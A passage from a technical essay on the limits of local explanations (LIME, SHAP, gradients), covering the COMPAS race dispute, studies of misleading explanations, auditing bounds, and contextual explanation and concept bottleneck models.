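| Typical error with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

Adding race reduced the error by only 2 to 3%. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

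A small gain in accuracy can still hide a difference that matters to defendants. If race enters the linear model as a single yes-or-no feature, an improvement from 0.573 to 0.562 requires a gap of at least 0.22 points between the two groups. That is as large as the effect of four years of age for someone under 33. The gap is large enough that "weak" understates it, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because it could come from the missing answers on work and education.

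### The replies

Northpointe had already criticized the regression in 2016. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* lists "misspecified regression models" among several errors. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also concluded that ProPublica's report rested on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression on the grounds that it was meant to test for a relationship between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend. The regression showed a relationship that age, sex, criminal history and even later offences didn't explain. ProPublica doesn't seem to have published a reply to Rudin and colleagues, whose work came later.

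ProPublica's defence holds up if the claim is that black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with similar records. This is true even if the cause is questions about jobs and education, and Rudin and colleagues also found a large coefficient for race when they repeated the regression on slightly different data. The defence is much weaker if the claim is that the regression isolated the effect of race, since it lacked inputs that ProPublica knew were in the formula. ProPublica's best-known finding doesn't depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by this standard.

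According to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), Northpointe also replied to the reanalysis, saying that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that the guide didn't cover transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that their curve for age may be right.

Two of Northpointe's other objections concern incomplete features. To check that their curve captured the full effect of age, Rudin and colleagues had modeled the remainder with and without age and found almost no difference in error (0.562 against 0.565 for the linear model). Northpointe pointed out that both versions included age at first arrest. This equals current age for someone with no earlier arrests, so it could partly replace age, and the errors would then differ little even if the remainder still depended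 on age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

Comparing the fits with and without race has a similar weakness, because criminal history correlates with race. If removing a feature barely changes the fit, the other features can replace it, but the model may still use it.

Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reanalysis had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the score's relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer. They had earlier described this dependence as weak, and now thought that cleaner data might let them recover it. Their evidence on age seems fairly strong, but nobody outside the company can confirm how much the score depends on anything else.

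### When an explanation leaves out race and gender

The COMPAS regression lacked features because ProPublica couldn't get them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied how people's trust changes when an explanation leaves out features that the model uses. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions, and used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features each.

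Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked the students which features a model should and should not use. Race and gender were the clear choices to exclude. The students most wanted a model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two preferred features. It was 83% accurate on held-out cases.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Fidelity was the share of held-out defendants for whom the explanation's prediction matched the classifier's.

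| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the preferred features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

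The classifier was the same every time, and the explanations differed little in fidelity. The students' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and their written reasons confirmed this. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

The groups had only about ten students each (9.1% would be one student in eleven), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as that between 9.1% and 70%, but it could easily produce the difference between 70% and 88%.

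High fidelity on held-out defendants did not rule out a misleading explanation, because the remaining features could largely make up for the omission of race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity while using none of the model's features. In their proof, the classifier checks whether x₂ is at least zero, the explanation checks x₁ instead, and the two features are always equal. This is omitted-variable bias with a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the classifier and the explanation would still agree about 86% of the time.

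Independent perturbations would have exposed the omission in the bail study. The classifier applies different rules to African American defendants, so changing only the race in a record sometimes changes its prediction, but never changes the prediction of an explanation that omits race.

The explanations in the study were sets of rules for all defendants, and Lakkaraju and Bastani chose which features to leave out, so their results don't show how often LIME's local explanations mislead people in ordinary use. The other six students could ask for different explanations of the same classifier, including ones that showed how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, which is close to the result for students who saw the actual rules. But six people are too few to show that asking questions solves the problem.

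## What a close fit tells about the model

Suppose two banks each use a classifier to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Bank A's classifier returns 0.9 if the applicant's income is above $20,000 and 0.2 otherwise. Bank B's ignores income and returns 0.9 if the applicant's savings are above $5,000 and 0.2 otherwise. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and savings of $40,000 asks both banks for an explanation. Each bank varies the applicant's income and savings by up to $10,000, gets 0.9 every time, and fits a linear surrogate with an intercept of 0.9 and two weights of zero. The two surrogates are identical and have no error, even on new points from the same neighbourhood.

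The applicant learns the classifier's output from either surrogate, and also learns that moderate changes in income or savings wouldn't affect it. That may be all they want to know. But they can't tell whether the classifier uses income or savings, or what it would output for a friend with the same savings and an income of $15,000. Bank A's classifier would give the friend 0.2, and Bank B's would give 0.9.

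The surrogates would fit just as well if the banks had used random numbers as features, so the fit can't show that income or savings matter. A close fit is weak evidence even if it is slightly more likely when the features matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model depends on certain features, and that LIME would fit closely 99% of the time if it does and 98% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing a close fit, they should raise their estimate from 50% to only 50.3%.

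The weights can be informative even when the fit is not. Here, weights of zero rule out any classifier whose output rises steadily with either number near this applicant. How much the applicant learns depends on which classifiers they thought possible before.

### A definition of "informative"

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made this idea precise. They start with a class F of functions that could be the model, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. For a model f and an instance x₀, they define two smaller sets:

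- F_predict contains the functions in F that have the same output as f at x₀.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation as f at x₀.

If the two sets are equal, the explanation is trivial because it rules out nothing beyond what the prediction already ruled out. An explanation that repeats the output is trivial, although it is perfectly faithful to the model. An explanation that highlights the largest feature of the instance without using the model is also trivial.

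Ruling out a few functions isn't enough to make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues require F_explain to have a strictly smaller Rademacher complexity than F_predict. Li and colleagues used this quantity to measure how well surrogates can fit noise, but here it measures how freely the possible models can still behave:

R_n(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

The points x₁ to x_n are drawn at random from the data, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average is over both the points and the signs. The value is high if, for almost any pattern of signs, the set contains a function that matches it.

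Decision trees show why the stricter requirement is needed. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient (the list of its slopes in each feature) is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ rules out only trees that jump exactly at x₀. The explanation is therefore nontrivial but uninformative, because the remaining trees can match random signs as well as the full set could.

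### How simple the model has to be

For straight-line models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. But for all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative, whatever the model, the instance or the number of points n. Any function that matches a given set of random signs can be bent to have the required gradient at x₀, in a region small enough to avoid all n points. The new function belongs to F_explain and matches the signs equally well, so the complexity doesn't fall.

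The same argument applies to functions that are almost linear but have tiny, steep ripples, since the gradient at x₀ may describe only a ripple. Limiting the slopes doesn't help by itself either, but the gradient becomes informative if how fast the slopes can change is also limited.

The definition can be worked out by hand for one feature. Let the feature be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with x₀ = 0.5, a gradient of zero at x₀, and n = 1. In every row below, slopes must lie between −1 and 1:

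| Most the slope can change per unit of x | Complexity, given the prediction | Complexity, given the gradient too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| no limit | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gradient meets the definition of informative in every row except the last, but when the slope can change by 100 per unit, learning the gradient reduces the complexity by only 2%. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much an explanation reveals, and leave open how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice. They note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model can be smooth in this sense and still do difficult tasks.

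An explanation can also become informative if it comes with a guarantee about more than one point. One such guarantee is local stability, which means explanations change only slowly within a stated distance of x₀. Gradients with this guarantee are informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes. Another guarantee is that a rule holds without exception in a region of the data, for example that every applicant with an income above $30,000 and savings above $10,000 gets a loan. Such a rule, called a perfect anchor, is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth. A rule with exceptions isn't informative for those trees, even if we know exactly how common the exceptions are.

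### Whether the result covers LIME

Günther and colleagues group LIME with gradient methods, but they prove their results only for the gradient itself. They expect many of these results to carry over to gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods. LIME's altered copies can be far from the instance, so the proof about bending a function near x₀ doesn't directly apply.

Günther and colleagues' result for SHAP suggests that LIME has the same problem. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average output among the features, by averaging the model's outputs over much of the data. They prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can match any finite set of points using regions so small that they hardly affect these averages.

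A similar construction seems to work for LIME. When LIME uses plain least squares and enough copies, its weights are also differences between averages. We can add a very narrow spike to the original model at each of the n points, so that the output there matches the random sign. The averages barely change, and a small correction elsewhere can restore them exactly. Except in extreme cases, the altered model has the same LIME explanation as the original but different outputs at all n points. If the class of possible models includes functions this spiky, LIME's explanation is not informative, even with unlimited copies.

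However, the definition is strict, because it allows someone to choose the spiky model after seeing the points. Predicting the model's output at a new, randomly chosen neighbour is easier, because a narrow spike will almost never be there. Suppose a surrogate's root mean squared error over the whole neighbourhood is 0.05. Then the probability that its error at a random new neighbour exceeds 0.2 is at most (0.05/0.2)² = 1/16, however complex the model is.

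A close fit that holds on new points shows that the surrogate will usually predict the model's outputs in that neighbourhood, but not that the surrogate's features are responsible for those outputs.

### What an outside auditor can check

The applicant has to rely on the bank's claim about how well the surrogate fits. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions an outsider would need to see to check such a claim. In its example, a company uses a model to screen job applicants. The company controls both the model and the explanations, and has a reason to make them look fair. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool what they were told. The auditor sees n randomly drawn cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but can't query the model on cases of their own choosing.

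In this setup, an explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple classifier meant to imitate the model there. The explanation's local loss is the share of the data in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor sets a threshold γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

The difficulty depends on the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest share of the data in any region the locality, λ. They prove that for any auditor there are a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

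n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the number of cases needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also give an auditing method that works for every model and explainer with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share.

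The factor 1/λ reflects how rarely cases fall in a small region. If a region contains a millionth of the data, an auditor needs a million cases on average to see one there, and 100 million to see a hundred. About six of the 6,172 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data would fall in a region with a thousandth of the data.

Regions with very little data are hard to avoid when there are many features. If 400 features were independent, even a region as broad as the middle 90% of each feature's values would contain only 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, of the data. Real features depend on one another, so the share would be larger, but probably still tiny.

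Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an example in which a linear explanation can be accurate only over a small region. The data lies on three nested spheres, and the model assigns one class to the middle sphere and the other class to the other two. For an instance on the outer sphere, every linear classifier has a local loss of at least 1/6 on any ball around the instance that contains more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one point in 3.5 billion with 21 features and one in 10¹⁹⁰ with 400.

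The lower bound is a worst case, proved using box-shaped regions with a constant prediction in each, so it doesn't show that every LIME explanation is hard to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that LIME's explanations take much the same form as those of gradient methods, and that its regions are probably tiny for images, since a surrogate for one photograph would hardly work for another. LIME's altered copies make auditing harder still, because photographs with greyed-out patches rarely occur in ordinary data. An auditor with only ordinary photographs might have no points in the neighbourhood.

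None of this applies to someone who can query the model freely, because they can create as many neighbours as they need. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend giving auditors more access to the model. They also stress that a low local loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Both banks' surrogates would have a low local loss, but they don't show which number each classifier uses.

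### The choice of neighbourhood

Even with unlimited access to the model, someone using LIME must choose which neighbourhood to use. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that LIME and seven other methods, including the most common version of SHAP and several based on gradients, all approximate the model locally with a linear function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error.

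Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless the model is as simple as the surrogate. Take the model f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. Near x = 0.1, the line 0.2x − 0.01 is accurate to within 0.01 for all x up to 0.2, but at x = 1 it is wrong by 0.81. The best line for the whole range, x − 1/8, is wrong by up to 1/8. Every line is therefore wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere in the range, which is all that the theorem guarantees. Local explanations can still be useful, but a claim of fidelity is incomplete unless it specifies the neighbourhood.

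In one test, Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They changed the features that each explanation method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. LIME was among the best methods when they set those features to zero, while plain and smoothed gradients did best when they added small random changes. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change it uses to build its explanations.

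They also point out that when LIME uses on-off features, its surrogate isn't strictly an approximation of the model, because the two take different inputs. This can completely hide a feature's effect. Suppose a model returns sin(πx) and the instance has x = 1. Switching the feature off by setting it to zero doesn't change the output, since sin(π) and sin(0) are both zero. LIME would give x a weight of zero with a perfect fit, although the model's output at x = 0.5 is 1.

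### Impossibility theorems for SHAP

The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) doesn't cover LIME, though the paper is sometimes a more natural source for doubts about explanation methods in general. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. LIME's weights don't have to add up to that difference, and Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME with the local approximations.

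When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average output. If the model returns 0.9 for an applicant and 0.5 on average, income gets a score of +0.4, even if a slightly higher income would lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for classes of models about as rich as ordinary neural networks, no test based on such scores can reliably distinguish two kinds of behaviour near an instance, such as the output rising or falling as a feature increases. The test's worst-case accuracies on the two kinds add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

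The evidence on LIME comes from experiments on eight datasets. For each dataset, ten neural networks were trained and 20 test examples were explained. The experiments tested whether the explanations predicted which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. On simple tabular data, LIME and the gradient methods could do better than SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, every method was close to random guessing, though the features were single pixels instead of LIME's usual patches.

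### The case for modest local use

Supporters of LIME could reply that their goal is to learn how a small change would affect one prediction, not to reconstruct the model. They can often learn this from a local fit. Bilodeau and colleagues support this view for the gradient by proving that it can reliably distinguish features that matter from those that don't if the changes are small enough.

How small is small enough depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result with one distance for a whole class of models, but this requires some limit on how abruptly those models can change. Without one, a model could be flat at the instance and rise sharply just before that distance. If the slope is s at the instance and can change by at most β per unit, then a change of h in the feature changes the output by

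s·h, with an error of at most β·h²/2

The predicted direction is therefore guaranteed to be right when h is less than 2|s|/β. For a slope of 0.3, the guarantee covers distances below 0.6 if β = 1, but only below 0.006 if β = 100. The theorem by Günther and colleagues uses the same limit on curvature to make the gradient informative, so the two results are compatible.

LIME removes whole words instead of making tiny changes, but the idea is similar. In the earlier film review, the surrogate correctly predicts whether deleting either word raises or lowers the model's output, and it is off by 0.06 each time.

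Single deletions don't require a surrogate, though. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then querying the model repeatedly. Deleting each word of a 200-word review in turn takes 201 queries, far fewer than LIME usually makes, and gives exact answers. A surrogate is more useful for summarising many combinations of deletions, since 200 words have far too many to test.

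Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation needs to describe only one decision. They reply that practical methods all examine the model away from the instance, and that an explanation method is hard or impossible to judge if every explanation stands alone. This is a good reason to evaluate methods over many instances, but it doesn't show that the loan applicant gains nothing from learning that another $5,000 in savings won't change the result.

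LIME still has several uses despite the theorems. Someone with access to the model can use a surrogate to predict the model's outputs in a stated neighbourhood, if the surrogate predicts new points there well. An engineer can also use LIME to find suspicious features. If LIME gives a large weight to the header word "Posting", the engineer can make two queries to the classifier, one with the word and one without it. A change in the output proves that the classifier uses the word, whatever the class of possible models. Explanations can also support broader conclusions when the model is known to be simple, such as a shallow decision tree.

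Showing that a model does not use a feature is much harder. Bank A's classifier depends entirely on income, yet income has a weight of zero for an applicant who earns $60,000. A zero weight on race for one defendant would be equally weak evidence that a risk score ignores race. More explanations of the same kind don't necessarily help. Günther and colleagues note that uninformative explanations remain uninformative no matter how many are combined.

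They therefore find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk applications, including those under the European Union's AI Act. They make an exception if the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. An outsider who sees only decisions and explanations would also have to trust the developer about that.

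## Models that predict through their explanations

To avoid misleading surrogates, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing propose building the linear model into the predictor. Their contextual explanation network (CEN) makes each prediction with the same weights that a person reads as the explanation. They also argue that a CEN's accuracy reveals whether its features are useful, but this depends on how the network learns to use its two inputs.

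### From a satellite image to a linear model

A CEN starts with an encoder, a neural network that reads only the context input c. The encoder returns K numbers, α₁(c) to α_K(c), which are never negative and add up to 1. These numbers are called attention, and they say how to mix the K linear models in a dictionary that all instances share. Each dictionary entry θₖ has its own intercept and weights. The CEN blends the entries,

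θ(c) = α₁(c)θ₁ + … + α_K(c)θ_K

and applies the resulting intercept b(c) and weights w(c) to the interpretable features x. With two classes, the prediction is

P(Y = 1 | x, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b(c) + w(c)·x)))

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the true labels as probable as possible. A small penalty pushes most of the dictionary's weights to zero.

In the Uganda task, c is the satellite images of a cluster of households and x is the survey. Suppose that the dictionary has two entries and the survey has two questions. (The numbers are invented.) The images show scattered huts, and the encoder puts 90% of its attention on the rural model:

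| | Intercept | Unburnt-brick walls | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban model | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rural model | 0.5 | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| Blend | 0.40 | 0.33 | −1.85 |

A cluster with brick walls and no electricity scores 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.73, which gives it a 67% probability of being poor. If the survey had recorded electricity, the score would be −1.12 and the probability 25%. A mixture of experts, an older design, would run both linear models and average their predictions, so no single set of weights would produce the result.

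Al-Shedivat and colleagues had 642 clusters, of which they used 500 for training. They converted the images into 4,096 numbers with a network that had learned to predict how brightly places are lit at night, and left that network unchanged because the dataset was so small. The table gives accuracy and AUC (short for AUROC), which is 50% for random guessing:

| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
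| Logistic regression | images | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Logistic regression | survey | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| Small neural network | both | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Mixture of experts | both | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| CEN | both | 81.5% | 84.2% |

The CEN could use up to 16 linear models but used only two. It applied one mostly to urban areas, around the big cities, and the other mostly to rural areas. The two models gave quite different weights to unreliable water and unburnt-brick walls, a difference that a single list of weights for the whole country would not show.

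The gain in accuracy is less certain. On 142 test clusters, the difference between 81.5% and 75.7% is about eight clusters. The appendix mentions five-fold cross-validation, which would test on all 642 clusters and make the difference about 37. The mixture of experts also has a slightly higher AUC than the CEN.

The encoder remains a black box, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge. A reader can see that electricity had a weight of −1.85 in this cluster, but not what in the images led the encoder to give it so much weight. Seeing the weights can still be useful. In a CEN that predicted the survival of hospital patients, plots of the weights led the researchers to a variable called "hospdead", which recorded whether the patient had died in hospital. They removed it because it revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

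### What LIME recovers from a CEN

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also state a theorem that LIME, applied to a CEN, recovers the CEN's own weights. The idea is simple if the images stay fixed and only the survey answers vary. The encoder then returns the same weights every time, so the log-odds b + w·x are exactly linear in x. Least squares recovers b and w from any sample with enough variety. The theorem also lets the images vary, under these conditions:

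- there are two classes, and the encoder returns one definite set of weights for each c;
- a small change in c changes the weights by at most a fixed multiple of that change;
- LIME samples close to the instance and fits the log-odds, where it normally fits probabilities;
- LIME uses no complexity penalty, and draws x and c independently of each other.

The printed conclusion, that the probability of an error larger than t in the weights goes to zero as t grows, is weak because it is true of any method that returns finite numbers. A more useful version, in which the error disappears as LIME draws more samples closer to the instance, seems to follow from the same conditions.

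The independence condition excludes LIME's usual procedure, where deleting a word changes both the text and the word list. For example, if a CEN has a single feature x computed from the input c, with x = c, and its encoder returns the weight w(c) = c, then the log-odds are x². At x = 1 the CEN applies a weight of 1, but the log-odds rise at a rate of 2, because increasing x also increases the weight. LIME would return 2. If it varied x and c independently, it would return 1, which matches the theorem. Both numbers are correct, since 2 is the effect of changing the whole input and 1 is the weight the CEN gave the feature.

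The theorem shows that LIME can find the right weights when a model is locally linear in the interpretable features. It can't show that the CEN's weights are meaningful, because LIME will also recover the weights of a CEN that ignores its features.

### How a CEN can ignore its features

Al-Shedivat and colleagues write that high accuracy in a CEN would indicate "a meaningful signal" in the features. In the same article, they explain that this inference can fail when the context alone is enough to predict the label, because the encoder can learn one set of weights per class and convey the label by which set it chooses.

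A CEN could classify the digits without using x if its dictionary had ten entries, each with weights of zero and a high intercept for one digit. Given a 7, the encoder would put all its attention on the entry for 7, and the prediction would be right whatever x contained. The CEN for pixels had 64 entries, more than enough for this. The intercept gives a LIME surrogate the same shortcut, except that the CEN learns it in training.

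The weights don't have to be zero, either. If a feature is always positive, the encoder can give it a weight of +5 for one class and −5 for the other. The feature would then look decisive in the explanation, although its value hardly matters.

To prevent this, Al-Shedivat and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards a high conditional entropy,

H(Y|θ) = −Σ P(y, θ) log₂ P(y|θ)

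where the sum runs over labels and sets of weights. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the label remains for someone who has seen the CEN's weights but not the features. If the weights give the label away, it is zero. If they say nothing about it and two classes are equally common, it is 1. A CEN that is accurate despite a high H(Y|θ) must be getting part of the answer from x.

They tried the penalty on artificial data in which the context alone separated two classes. Without the penalty, a CEN with two dictionary entries used one entry for each class, but with it, the CEN chose lines that separated the classes within each context. On the real datasets, the penalty generally didn't affect accuracy until it became very large.

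To estimate H(Y|θ), the method keeps the weights fixed, applies them to other feature values x′ and averages the predictions. If the average prediction is confident, the weights alone determine the answer. An earlier version of the paper drew x′ from the whole dataset, while the journal article draws it from the features that could accompany the same context. But when x is computed from c, as it is for digits and reviews, only one x goes with each c, so the average covers a single point and the estimate measures only the uncertainty in the CEN's own prediction. Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggest slightly changing x to get around this, but the result then depends on how large the changes are.

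A CEN can also have high entropy when its predictions depend on a feature that is irrelevant to the label. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x be the result of a coin toss, also +1 or −1, that has nothing to do with y. Suppose the encoder can determine both from c, just as a network that reads a whole image has access to an irrelevant pixel, and returns the weight w = y·x. The prediction w·x is then always y, but w alone reveals nothing about y, so the CEN has perfect accuracy and the maximum entropy of 1 bit. There is no sign that CENs learn to do this in practice, and they can't if the noise in x is hidden from the encoder, as it was in the noise experiment.

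### A bound that fails for two classes

How much do the features contribute? Al-Shedivat and colleagues answer with a lower bound. Let Pₑ be the error of the best guess from the weights alone, |Y| the number of classes and h(p) the uncertainty of an event with probability p, which is never more than 1 bit. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y|θ)

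Replacing h(Pₑ) by 1 and |Y| − 1 by |Y| only makes the left side larger, so Pₑ is at least (H(Y|θ) − 1)/log₂|Y|. If the whole CEN has an error of at most ε, the features improve its accuracy by at least

(H(Y|θ) − 1)/log₂|Y| − ε

With ten classes, an entropy of 3 bits and an error of 1%, the bound is 2/3.32 − 0.01, or about 0.59, so the CEN would lose at least 59 percentage points of accuracy without the features. At an entropy of 1 bit, the bound is below zero.

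With two classes, the entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing for the film reviews or for poverty in Uganda. This happens because the bound replaces h(Pₑ) with 1, which discards all the information when there are only two classes. Keeping h(Pₑ) gives a useful bound, h(Pₑ) ≥ H(Y|θ).

For Uganda, Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate the entropy at 77% for one of the two linear models and 72% for the other, presumably as a share of 1 bit. They consider this high and say it makes them confident in the explanations. But a split of 77.5% to 22.5% between the classes gives an entropy of 0.77 bits, and a split of 80% to 20% gives 0.72 bits. Someone who knew only which linear model the encoder had picked could guess the more common class and be correct about 78 to 80% of the time. The whole CEN was correct 81.5% of the time, so the survey answers would add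 only about two to four percentage points.

That would be surprising, since logistic regression on the same images was right only 62.5% of the time. The entropy estimates may be too low, or logistic regression may have overfitted its 4,096 image features with only 500 examples. Either way, the best evidence that the survey contains signal about poverty comes from a plain logistic regression on the survey alone, without a CEN, which had an AUC of 82.2%.

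### Where the 40 to 60% comes from

The journal article nevertheless reports that the explanations contribute 40 to 60% on the film reviews and 10 to 20% on the digits, even without the entropy penalty. These figures measure something other than the bound does. They are relative reductions in error:

(error from c alone − error from c and x) / error from c alone

Al-Shedivat and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound but don't explain how they computed it. It can't come from the printed bound, which is negative for the reviews. It may come from Fano's inequality before the simplification, or they may have compared the CEN with the baseline network. The LSTM's error of 13.2% in the symposium paper and the CEN's 6.5% in the journal article give a reduction of 51%, in the middle of the range. But the same comparison gives roughly zero for the digits, where the CNN and the CEN have almost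 the same error.

The percentages mean very different things in absolute terms. Dividing the CEN's error by one minus the reduction gives the error that the context alone would have:

| | CEN's error | Implied error from c alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, bag of words | 6.5% | 10.9 to 16.3% | 4 to 10 points |
| Digits, pixels | 0.76% | 0.84 to 0.95% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |

If these lower bounds are close to the true values, the encoder could convey the right digit through its choice of weights more than 99% of the time, and the pixels corrected fewer than 20 of the 10,000 test images. Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that CENs learn "meaningful, non-spurious explanations" even without the penalty, which is plausible for the reviews but seems generous for the digits. Their experiments with less training data also suggest this difference. On the reviews, a CEN with topics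 matched the LSTM with about a tenth as many examples, while on the digits no CEN needed fewer examples than the CNN.

### Why noise hurt the CENs anyway

In the noise experiment, the CENs' encoders could have passed on the label, but the CENs' errors rose. Al-Shedivat and colleagues don't explain why, though several causes are plausible.

One is the sheer size of the noise. At −30 dB, the noise in each pixel is 32 times the pixel's own spread. If the 400 weights have a typical size of w, the noise shifts each class score by about 32 × √400 × w, or 640w. To keep this below 1, the weights must shrink to less than 0.002, and networks usually start training with weights many times larger. Until then the scores are almost random, and the encoder gets little useful feedback. (This assumes that nobody rescaled the features after adding the noise.)

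The CEN might also have memorised the noise. One of the article's tables gives the number of word features as 20,000. If each training review kept the same noise throughout, a linear model with that many noisy features could fit all 20,000 training labels without help from the encoder, but it would then fail on new reviews. A third possibility is that the researchers used the entropy penalty, which discourages the solution that ignores x. The article doesn't say whether they did.

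None of these causes guarantees that a CEN will miss the shortcut. With rescaled features, fresh noise in every round of training and no penalty, it might well find the shortcut and keep its error low even when the features are pure noise. A collapse in accuracy is a sign of bad features or failed training, but good accuracy doesn't prove that the features are good unless a model using the context alone would have been much less accurate. When a CEN's accuracy does collapse, it also predicts worse than a CNN that reads the same clean digits, which stays accurate.

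### Bottlenecks made of named concepts

Concept bottleneck models also predict through something a person can read. A network predicts features called concepts, such as whether a patient's tremor has increased, and a second model predicts the label from those concepts. People usually supply the true concept values for the training data. A CEN instead takes the features as given and uses a network to choose the weights.

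The concept scores can be hard (yes or no) or soft (such as a probability of 0.83). Most models use soft scores, which can also carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether a model could tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a model that used these values could only guess. They first trained a network to predict the concepts, without showing it the odd-or-even task, and then trained a second network to do the task using the first network's scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

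The scores remained informative because a network's confidence that a digit is not a 4 depends on what the digit looks like. Mahinpei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between the score for "is a 4" and the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Someone inspecting the finished model would see that "is a 4" helps to predict the answer, even though the data contains no 4s.

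Next they replaced the concepts with random ones. Each concept recorded whether a randomly weighted sum of an image's pixels fell below a random threshold. The images were zeros, ones, sixes and sevens, and the task was again odd or even:

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard scores | Accuracy, soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A similar network that read the pixels directly reached 99%. Despite their meaningless names, however, the "random" concepts carried information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues drew all the pixel weights between 0 and 1, so each weighted sum mostly measured how much ink the digit had. Zeros and sixes generally have more ink than ones and sevens, and the task was to separate these two pairs. This is probably why even the hard scores did so well.

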